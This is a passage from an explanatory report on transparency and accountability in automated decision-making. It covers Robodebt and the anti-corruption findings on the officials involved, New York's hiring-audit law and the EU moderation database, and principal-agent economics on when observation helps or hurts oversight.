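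The department could comply with a tribunal ruling by dropping one person's debt. It did not appeal, so it avoided a ruling from a higher body and went on averaging other people's incomes. By 19 April its staff had listed ten cases in which the tribunal had overturned debts from the automated system, and had sent summaries to the chief counsel, Annette Musolino. One official had worried that failing to contest such a ruling would "open up Pandora's box".

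In July a barrister, Peter Hanks, gave the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law, and his subject was averaging. Nine Human Services staff registered, and one of the department's senior lawyers emailed Musolino a running commentary during the talk. Golightly had suggested beforehand that a colleague call the Ombudsman, whose office was also due to speak, to impress on him that more "negativity" would not help anyone. The legal objection had now reached the department's top lawyer from both a tribunal member and a leading barrister, but the scheme continued.

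Robodebt ended after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, found in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Social Services lawyers had given similar advice in 2014. The Solicitor-General's opinion probably had more effect because the adviser's rank and independence meant that neither department could easily set it aside in favour of its own staff's advice. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

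### Two commissions and six people

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the head of the anti-corruption commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired judge reconsidered the decision, and Kilgour began her investigation in April 2025. She held her hearings in private and published her report on 11 March 2026.

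| | Royal Commission's sealed chapter, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew of the averaging and the legal objection, and did nothing to see that Cabinet was properly informed | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials. Intent to mislead Cabinet not established |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman at a first meeting and in two written replies | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman in the two replies, but not at the meeting |
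| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and acted to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
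| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Took no step to see that legislation followed. May have known that the submission misled Cabinet, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

The commissions had different tasks. Holmes examined how the scheme came about and referred conduct that might amount to corruption. Kilgour had to decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether each person had acted corruptly as defined by statute. She agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms but wrote that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. Clearing someone of corrupt conduct therefore does not mean that they did their job well. Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not admit what they had told her investigation.

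Withnell told the Royal Commission he believed Human Services had abandoned averaging. He told Kilgour he had expected the department to keep it only as a last resort after a manual investigation. His lawyers argued that he had merely passed on Golightly's intentions on her instructions, and that Social Services was not misled. Kilgour rejected all this, mainly because Withnell knew the department could not investigate so many cases by hand. She thought he had most likely acted alone, worn down by Golightly. Witnesses described Golightly as a bully to whom few subordinates dared bring bad news, though several also said she was honest.

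Wilson denied intending to mislead, though she conceded that she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the first reply. Her lawyers said that her staff had drafted the second reply, that she received hundreds of emails a day, and that she had sought legal advice as soon as she learned of the averaging. Kilgour concluded that Wilson feared blame for having let the scheme through. Kilgour reasoned partly that an honest official who had just discovered the deception would have been outraged and reported it, which the lawyers called an unproven assumption. They have a point, since people react to bad news in many ways. The second reply is better evidence, because it attributed Social Services' change of mind to adjustments by Human Services, whereas Wilson said she had relied on a promise of no averaging and had since learned that Human Services had broken it.

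Halbert, who sent that reply, said its explanation came from Kimber and his staff. She had not worked on the scheme between February 2015 and late 2016, and Kilgour accepted that she and her staff may have written the reply honestly. Campbell told the investigation she did not recall Golightly telling her that Social Services had dropped its demand for legislation. Holmes had also found that Campbell told the consulting firm PwC not to deliver a nearly finished report on the scheme, but none of the documents PwC gave Kilgour recorded such an instruction.

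In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the outcome and blamed officials for failing to give ministers accurate advice. He wrote that history would have been very different if Social Services had not "withheld their advice that legislation was required". That fairly describes the Cabinet submission, but the brief he signed in February 2015 had mentioned the need for legislation. Kilgour accepted that a minister handling 51 proposals would rely on the later papers, and she found no evidence that he had asked officials to avoid legislating. If she is right, a minister can receive a warning and then overlook it because a later document omits it.

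### Would publishing the use of automation have helped?

The Royal Commission recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. It also recommended that they make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek repeated this in March 2026 in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*.

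Freedom of information law already requires agencies to publish information they use in making decisions about the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, as a member of the public might. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that only four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it at all. None of the 23 had published a policy on it.

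The 17 per cent is not a compliance rate, because agencies with authority to automate may not do so, and the OAIC did not ask whether they did. The OAIC reported outside evidence of undisclosed use at two more agencies, although its table of results shows three. Most of the agencies known to automate had therefore disclosed it, but those disclosures are a main source of information about which agencies automate.

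Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, was one of the four. Its web page on automation describes three broad types, but the OAIC judged that none of the four was clear about how it used automation. The OAIC plans to name automated decisions expressly in its publication guidelines. The Department of Education acknowledges the case for transparency in its *Consultation on revisions to part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*, but observes that the draft would significantly change what agencies publish.

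From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to privacy law will also require organisations to state in their privacy policies whether they use automation to make, or substantially and directly help make, decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The policies must state whether any such automation uses those people's personal information.

If this duty had applied in 2015, Human Services would have had to disclose that a computer program used personal information in decisions about debts, but not to publish the formula, the error rate or the legal advice. Our casual worker would have learned that a program was involved, but not that it had divided her wages by 26.

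Publishing the business rules would have helped more. Recipients could have seen why old payslips mattered, and welfare lawyers could have challenged the use of income averaging more than a year before it became publicly controversial. Wilson could have checked Withnell's assurance against the rules. Earlier publication might have prevented many of the first debts.

But averaging was common knowledge by January 2017, and most of the reviews came after that. Outsiders lacked the government's own legal advice, which the new duty does not cover. Ministers had not seen that advice with the Cabinet submission either. The duty would have made the scheme slightly more visible without fixing the steps that failed, which were getting the legal objection to Cabinet and making officials act on the rulings against them.

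Other recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address those failures more directly. One is that any advice on whether a proposal needs legislation should go to Cabinet with the proposal. This would have put the 2014 advice in front of ministers, though Human Services could still have claimed that it concerned an earlier version. The Commission therefore also recommended that the proposal state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. It also recommended that departments have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's important first-tier rulings on social security be published.

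The Prime Minister's department told Kilgour in February 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on legal advice to Cabinet and on the Ombudsman. None of those recommendations requires an Ombudsman to publish a conclusion by staff that a scheme is unlawful.

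## New York's hiring law and Europe's moderation database: results published to everyone

Australia's new privacy duty will require organisations to tell people that a program was used in a decision, but not how well the program works. In New York City, employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must already have it tested for bias every year and publish the results. When an online platform restricts a user's post or account, the European Union requires it to report the decision to a public database. New York employers have published very little, while European platforms have filed billions of reports.

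### What employers must publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Such a tool might score CVs, rank applicants or recommend whom to interview. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool's use and list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can post this notice in the jobs section of its website and need not offer any other method of selection.

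The city council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, postponed the start twice while it wrote the rules, and the law took effect in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

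Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women and selects 200 of the men (40 per cent) and 140 of the women (28 per cent). The impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended. The tool would have had to select 160 women to reach 0.80.

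Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios in a full audit. Local Law 144 sets no minimum for any of them. New York City's rules give a made-up example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others. The ratios are also unstable for small groups. In the example, only 12 Asian women applied and three scored above the median. If a fourth had, their ratio would have been about 0.44.

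The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group. Amsterdam's analysts had to find out whether each flagged application was sound in order to count wrong flags, but the impact ratio can be calculated without checking whether any decision was right. A tool that selected at random would do very well on it. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 may be biased, or it may be choosing accurately from groups that differ in relevant experience. The ratio therefore summarizes action information and doesn't show how many good applicants the tool rejected.

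For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this measure can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, it selects 15 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women, so the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

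### Why an employer's silence shows so little

Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. A firm that gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, an interview 35 and references 25 is covered. If it changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, it is not covered, although the software is the same and the firm may hire nearly the same people. Applicants cannot see the weights. The employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

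Lucas Wright and colleagues examined the effects in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. The team verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

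The figures of 5 per cent for audits and 3 per cent for notices are not compliance rates, mainly because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The sample also consisted mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. It included employers whose audits the team had already found in a pilot study, which would tend to raise the count.

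Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer may have no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have judged itself exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers to keep private. It may have sent its notices by post or email, or put the documents on a page where nobody finds them. They call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

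The compliance rate cannot be calculated from published audits without knowing how many employers use covered tools. Suppose 50 employers out of 1,000 publish an audit. If 60 of the 1,000 use covered tools, 83 per cent of those with a duty to publish have done so. If 600 use them, the figure is about 8 per cent.

If every employer with hiring software had to publish an audit, an applicant could reasonably be suspicious of an employer that did not. Because some tools are exempt, the applicant can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or breaking the law. Even a published audit doesn't show that the law applies, since one employer in the study posted an audit under a long disclaimer stating that its tool was not covered.

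Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year without publishing at $547,500, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A plaintiff could use a published ratio of 0.60 as evidence. In interviews for a companion study, auditors reported that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below four-fifths, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found, just over 2 per cent, were below 0.8. Elsewhere the paper gives the share above that line as 96 per cent, which would leave about 4 per cent below it. Either figure would be expected if employers published mostly good results, but the researchers concede that their data cannot prove that they did.

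The legal risk has since risen under state law and fallen under federal law. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, a state law signed in December 2025 expressly allows claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, without proof of intent. New York courts had mostly accepted such claims already. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give these claims low priority.

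An employer that pays for an audit but does not publish it still learns its own ratios, and can then replace the tool or change the cut-off score without telling anyone. The law might therefore reduce discrimination in ways outsiders cannot observe, and a defender of the audits could fairly say that the low publication rate does not show they are useless. Wright and colleagues conclude only that researchers cannot tell whether discrimination has gone down, gone up or become harder to monitor.

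### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, draws on a larger collection and gives a less favourable picture of the tools. They gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons involving race, alone or combined with sex, and none from comparing men with women overall.

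This finding conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because the two teams counted different things. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit had an independent 3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one such ratio. Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows that rare low ratios can still affect most audits. A single low ratio is therefore not proof that a tool is biased, particularly if the group is small.

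Many of the ratios are themselves uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the omission could matter. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate must lie within these limits:

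*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate could be as low as 36 ÷ 150, or 24 per cent, and as high as 86 ÷ 150, or 57 per cent. If the men's rate stays at 40 per cent, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.43.

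On these assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. Auditors could easily narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the city does not require it.

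The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so a reader often cannot tell how much of an audit describes the employer that posted it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools seemed to share some results. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data. About 16 per cent of the reports did so, and in one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats real people.

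The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting these documents, because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Job seekers have far less time, and even the trained Cornell students described the search as frustrating. Fewer than a third of the documents the students identified as audit reports actually were audit reports. Restaurants, by contrast, post their hygiene grades where customers can see them when deciding whether to go in. An applicant who finds an audit and dislikes the ratios usually has no option but to not apply, and she has no comparable figures for employers whose managers read the CVs themselves.

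### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

Because individual applicants could do little, the law depended on the city agency. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. Mayuga added that the agency had not received many complaints and would continue an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

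The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, investigated why there were so few complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises his office's December 2025 report, which covered the first two years of enforcement. The auditors made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also often don't know that software has assessed them, so they have nothing to complain about. The low number of complaints was therefore no better evidence of compliance than the low number of audits was of violations.

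The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has tested these in a hearing, and one company may account for several, but the difference is still large. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

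All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The agency's review therefore could not have found an employer that used a covered tool but had not published an audit.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and read audits more closely. But Timko and Schmidt report that the agency declined to study why complaints were rare, set up ways to find violations without them, or investigate all of the 17 potential problems. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The agency agreed to examine disclosed information more carefully but not to look for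 undisclosed use. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave it no power to look for such use, but the Comptroller's office found that the agency could act without a complaint and rarely did.

The agency has become much more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's review of his first ten months, describes plans for 71 more staff, a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency and two others warned that relying on an algorithm does not excuse breaking the law. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 among the laws the agency enforces but names no case under it. The new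 division could help enforce that law if it obtained records from employers that have published nothing, since lack of expertise was one of the agency's main excuses.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that borrows from New York's and applies from October 2027. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, and employers must tell applicants the tool's name, its purpose and the data it uses. The law does not require a bias audit, and the legislature dropped an earlier proposal that rejected applicants be told the main reasons for the decision. Applicants in Connecticut will be more likely than those in New York to learn that a tool assessed them, but less likely to find any figures on how it treats people like them.

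### Europe's record of every moderation decision

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives platforms much less freedom to disclose nothing. When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible, cuts off payments for it or suspends an account, it must send the user a "statement of reasons". All but the smallest platforms must also send a version without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Anyone can search or download the database.

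When a platform's software detects and removes a video that it classes as a scam, the database entry records the type of restriction, the type of content, the countries where the restriction applies, and the dates of the video and of the decision. It states whether the platform considers the video illegal or only contrary to its own terms, and gives the category of violation. It also records whether someone reported the video or the platform found it, whether software detected it, and whether software made the decision fully, partly or not at all. Short text fields give the facts and the rule the platform applied, but the entry does not include the video itself.

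*The Digital Services Act Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analyses all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which did not entirely suit what they had to report. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent with the platforms' own transparency reports. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. For instance, its entries indicated that it used no automation, while its transparency report described automated moderation.

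In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) combined a legal analysis with a sample of 131 million entries from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but thought compliance was still a problem because the form leaves platforms so much discretion. A New York employer can decide it has nothing to report, while a European platform has to report but chooses the category and writes the explanation itself, so two platforms may describe the same kind of removal differently. Both studies cover the database's first months, when platforms were still adapting to it, so later entries may be more consistent.

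Even better entries would not show how often the platforms are wrong, which is the most important question. Readers cannot identify false positives because they cannot see the posts to check whether they broke a rule. False negatives are missing because platforms file nothing about harmful posts they leave up. If one platform reports ten times as many removals as another, it may be stricter, have more users, or have more scams to remove. Platforms publish totals for complaints and reversed decisions in separate reports, but readers cannot connect those totals to individual entries. The reversals also cover only decisions that users appealed.

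Rieder and Hofmann (2020) argue in *Towards Platform Observability* that one look inside an algorithm is of little use when platforms change all the time, and that the public needs the means to observe their behaviour continuously. Judged this way, the database does fairly well. Its entries are dated and share a format, so a researcher can see whether a platform began to remove more posts after an election or a rule change, or handed more decisions to software. The finding about X also supports this view, because outsiders discovered the contradiction from public data, without a leak or the company's help, and the Commission could then ask the company to explain it. In New York, by contrast, Gerchick's team had to spend much of its effort just finding the documents.

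This defence works for questions about patterns and changes, but less well for a user whose post a platform removed by mistake or a regulator who wants to know whether moderation is accurate. They need outcome information, which 353 million pieces of action information do not provide.

The two laws fail at different stages between recording information and acting on it. In New York, employers keep most results to themselves, and the agency has examined only what a few employers chose to release. In Europe, the public and the Commission receive enormous numbers of records, but each contains too little information to judge the decision. New York's agency could learn a good deal from a count of the employers that use hiring software, but more records would not help the Commission.

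For New York's hiring law, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. That would make the audits easy to find, but employers that considered themselves exempt would still not register, so the city would also have to make them declare what software they use and why they think the law does not cover it. The most useful addition to the European database would be a much smaller set of data. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of posts, some removed and some left up, without knowing what the platform had decided. A few thousand such judgments would give a rough error rate for each large platform, which the existing entries cannot provide.

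## When more information helps the person in charge, and when it hurts

Economists have a general explanation for why a little information can help a principal more than a lot. They have also found cases in which a principal does better by not looking at the information.

### What makes a signal worth having

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström studied a principal who pays an agent but cannot see how hard he works. Results depend partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. A flat wage gives him no reason to make an effort, but pay based on results exposes him to the risk of bad luck, and he wants compensation for that risk. Holmström proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, allows a contract that is better for both.

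His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), states the result as the "informativeness principle". An extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds to what the principal's other signals already reveal about the agent's conduct. Let *x* be the result, *y* the extra signal and *e* the agent's effort. The extra signal is worthless when

*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) × *h*(*y* | *x*)

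Here *f* is the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together at a given level of effort, *g* is the probability of *x* at that effort, and *h* is the probability of *y* once *x* is known. Effort does not appear in *h*, so a principal who knows *x* learns nothing more about effort from *y*. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and pay the rest, because the insurer can't learn anything about the precautions from the size of the loss.

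A signal can also be valuable when the agent has no control over it. Suppose a lending manager either checks her credit model carefully or neglects it. In a normal year, the chance of high defaults is 10 per cent if she is careful and 40 per cent if she is not. In a recession, the chances are 50 and 90 per cent. Neglect makes high defaults four times as likely in a normal year, but only 1.8 times as likely in a recession, so her board needs to know the state of the economy to judge her fairly. Holmström adds that removing luck from an agent's pay can distort other choices. For instance, an oil executive whose pay was adjusted to remove the effect of oil prices would have less reason to consider them when investing.

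*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends Holmström's principle to cases where his original mathematical method may fail. But he assumes the principal can promise in advance to make pay depend on every signal, and many principals can't.

### Why a manager may ignore what she knows

A board may have little choice but to keep its head of lending or replace her, and she then has a strong interest in looking able. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that a principal in this position can lose by seeing more. His model has five steps:

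1. The world is in one of two states, and nobody knows which.
2. The agent is either able or less able, and neither she nor the principal knows which.
3. The agent privately receives evidence about the state, which is more reliable if she is able.
4. She chooses one of two actions. The consequence is good if the action suits the state and bad if it does not.
5. The principal sees the consequence, and perhaps the action too, and revises his opinion of her ability.

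The agent cares only about that opinion. The principal wants a good consequence now, but also wants to learn whether she is worth keeping.

Suppose the manager has to decide whether to replace the bank's credit model with a new one. The new model is better in half of such cases, and half of all managers are able. When the new model is better, an able manager's evidence always shows it. When the old one is better, her evidence is no more reliable than a coin toss. A less able manager's evidence is always a coin toss. The probabilities are those of Prat's own example, and in 80 such decisions they give the following numbers:

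| | New model is better | Old model is better |
|---|---|---|
| Able manager, evidence favours new model | 20 | 10 |
| Able manager, evidence favours old model | 0 | 10 |
| Less able manager, evidence favours new model | 10 | 10 |
| Less able manager, evidence favours old model | 10 | 10 |

Managers who follow their evidence are right in 50 of the 80 cases. If the board sees only whether the decision turned out well, it will think a successful manager 60 per cent likely to be able (30 of 50) and an unsuccessful one 33 per cent likely (10 of 30). (Prat prints 40 per cent for the second figure, but this must be a mistake, because the average of the two, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, has to be one half.) Each manager therefore wants to be right, and following her evidence gives her the best chance.

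Now suppose the board also sees which model she chose. If she chose the new model and it proves better, she is 67 per cent likely to be able (20 of 30). If she kept the old model and the new one proves better, the board knows she is not able, because an able manager would have known. If the old model proves better, the board learns nothing about her, because both kinds of manager were guessing. Choosing the new model can therefore only help her reputation. A manager whose evidence favours the old model can expect the board to think her 56 per cent likely to be able if she chooses the new one anyway, and 33 per cent if she keeps the old.

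She will therefore ignore her evidence, and the board will realise this. In equilibrium, every manager makes the same choice regardless of her evidence. Watching the manager hurts the board in two ways, because the decision is right only half the time and the board learns nothing about whom to keep.

Conformity depends on how one-sided ability is. Let *r* be the able manager's advantage in recognising that the old model is better, divided by her advantage in recognising that the new one is. If the two states are equally likely, managers follow their evidence under full observation only when

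P(evidence for new | old better) ÷ P(evidence for new | new better) ≤ *r* ≤ P(evidence for old | old better) ÷ P(evidence for old | new better)

Prat shows that the principal should observe the action if and only if the condition holds. If the states are not equally likely, both limits are multiplied by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the new model is better. In the example, *r* is zero and the lower limit is 50 ÷ 75, or two-thirds, so the condition fails. If able managers recognised a better old model 75 per cent of the time, *r* and the lower limit would both be one half, and the condition would just hold. The board could then watch the choice without harm and would learn more about its managers.

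The board will find it hard to keep a promise not to examine the manager's choice, because once she has made it, the board always gains by looking. Prat finds that the board gains most when the evidence is one-sided, which is also when the promise matters most.

Prat also found that the two kinds of information complement each other. Only the fear of failure deters a manager from conforming, so the more likely the board is to learn the consequence, the more often it can check the action without making managers conform. In the example, if the board always learns the consequence, managers will follow their evidence as long as the chance that it checks their choice is at most 29 per cent. If the board learns the consequence only half the time, the limit falls to 15 per cent. The checks also have to be random. A board that examined choices only after failures, as many organisations do, would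 make managers conform again, because choosing the new model and failing looks better than keeping the old one and failing.

According to Prat, this helps explain why all of the more than 30 countries with open government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. He also cites a finding that American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the fund managers, performed worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. This finding is weak support because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

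### When seeing the consequences also hurts

In Prat's model, all mistakes are equally harmful. Fox and Van Weelden (2012) found in *Costly transparency* that when some mistakes are worse than others, observing consequences can hurt too. Suppose a manager's evidence puts the chance that a credit model is faulty at 40 per cent, and that leaving a faulty model running does ten times as much harm as switching off a sound one. She should switch it off, because the expected harm is 0.6 if she does (0.6 × 1) and 4 if she does not (0.4 × 10). But the model is still more likely to be sound than faulty, so a manager who wants to be proved right will leave it running. The temptation is stronger if the board can check afterwards whether she was right. Telling her to consider the harm may not help much if her next employer looks only at how often she was right.

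Fox and Van Weelden also found that when one state of the world is likely enough beforehand, the principal should never observe both the action and its consequences. This limits Prat's advice, because a system that has worked for years is usually unlikely to have a serious fault.

With automated decisions, these results apply mainly to the people responsible for the model. A credit-scoring model has no career to protect and gives an applicant the same score whether or not anyone reads the log, so a bank can record every score without affecting the model's decisions. But its vendor and the manager who chose it have reputations at stake. The vendor may tune the model to make the decisions that buyers expect of a clever one. If the board reads a list of every case in which the manager overruled the model, she may stop overruling it, even with good evidence that it is wrong, because the board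 expects able managers to agree with a good model. The bank also can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. By Prat's reasoning, this makes it riskier for the board to watch each of the manager's choices.

These results don't justify hiding error rates from a board, because the danger in Prat's model comes from watching individual choices. Fox and Van Weelden's result is a reason to report the two types of error separately, with the harm each causes, rather than as a single accuracy score.

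### Sound decisions with bad results

The boards in these models draw correct conclusions from what they see, but real people often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know that luck determined the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

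The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

The students may have assumed that the physician knew something they did not. A death would then be evidence of bad judgment. Baron and Hershey tested this with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the odds. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 participants rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and again found the bias. It also dropped the original design, in which each participant rated both versions of a case and could remember the earlier answer.

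Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes useful for judging decisions. If a board does not know what the manager knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. A series of results can also correct everyone's estimate of the risks. This fits Holmström's principle that a result is uninformative only if the board already knows everything relevant about what the manager did.

Large numbers of decisions help to separate judgment from luck. Suppose a model approves 10,000 loans that each have a 5 per cent chance of default. About 500 will default, and some of those approvals will look foolish afterwards. A newspaper could turn any one of them into a scandal. But if the defaults are independent, chance alone will rarely push the overall rate below 4.6 or above 5.4 per cent. A single default would not need an explanation, but a rate of 7 per cent would need one, such as a recession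 or a bad model.

### A presumption based on errors

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose that disclosure should begin with such rates. They treat the public as the principal, and government agencies and private firms as its agents when their decisions affect people's rights. This fits a lender poorly, because a lender answers to its owners first, though laws against discrimination do give it duties to the public. But their argument needs only the weaker premise that the lender does not bear the full consequences of its mistakes. It may then spend too little on accuracy, or reduce the errors that its overseers notice and neglect the rest, and it has reason to hide the result.

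Under their proposal, an organisation that makes important automated decisions would first have to disclose its error profile and how its decisions are distributed across groups. Few errors of either type would raise little suspicion. Many errors of both types, an imbalance between them, or large differences between groups would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The organisation would then have to justify the pattern or reveal more, in stages, about its data, its objectives and eventually the model. If it could not produce an error profile, regulators might ban the system.

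Suppose a lender discloses the following figures for two groups. In each group, 10 per cent of applicants would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay, but refused | 720 of 7,200 (10%) | 540 of 1,800 (30%) |
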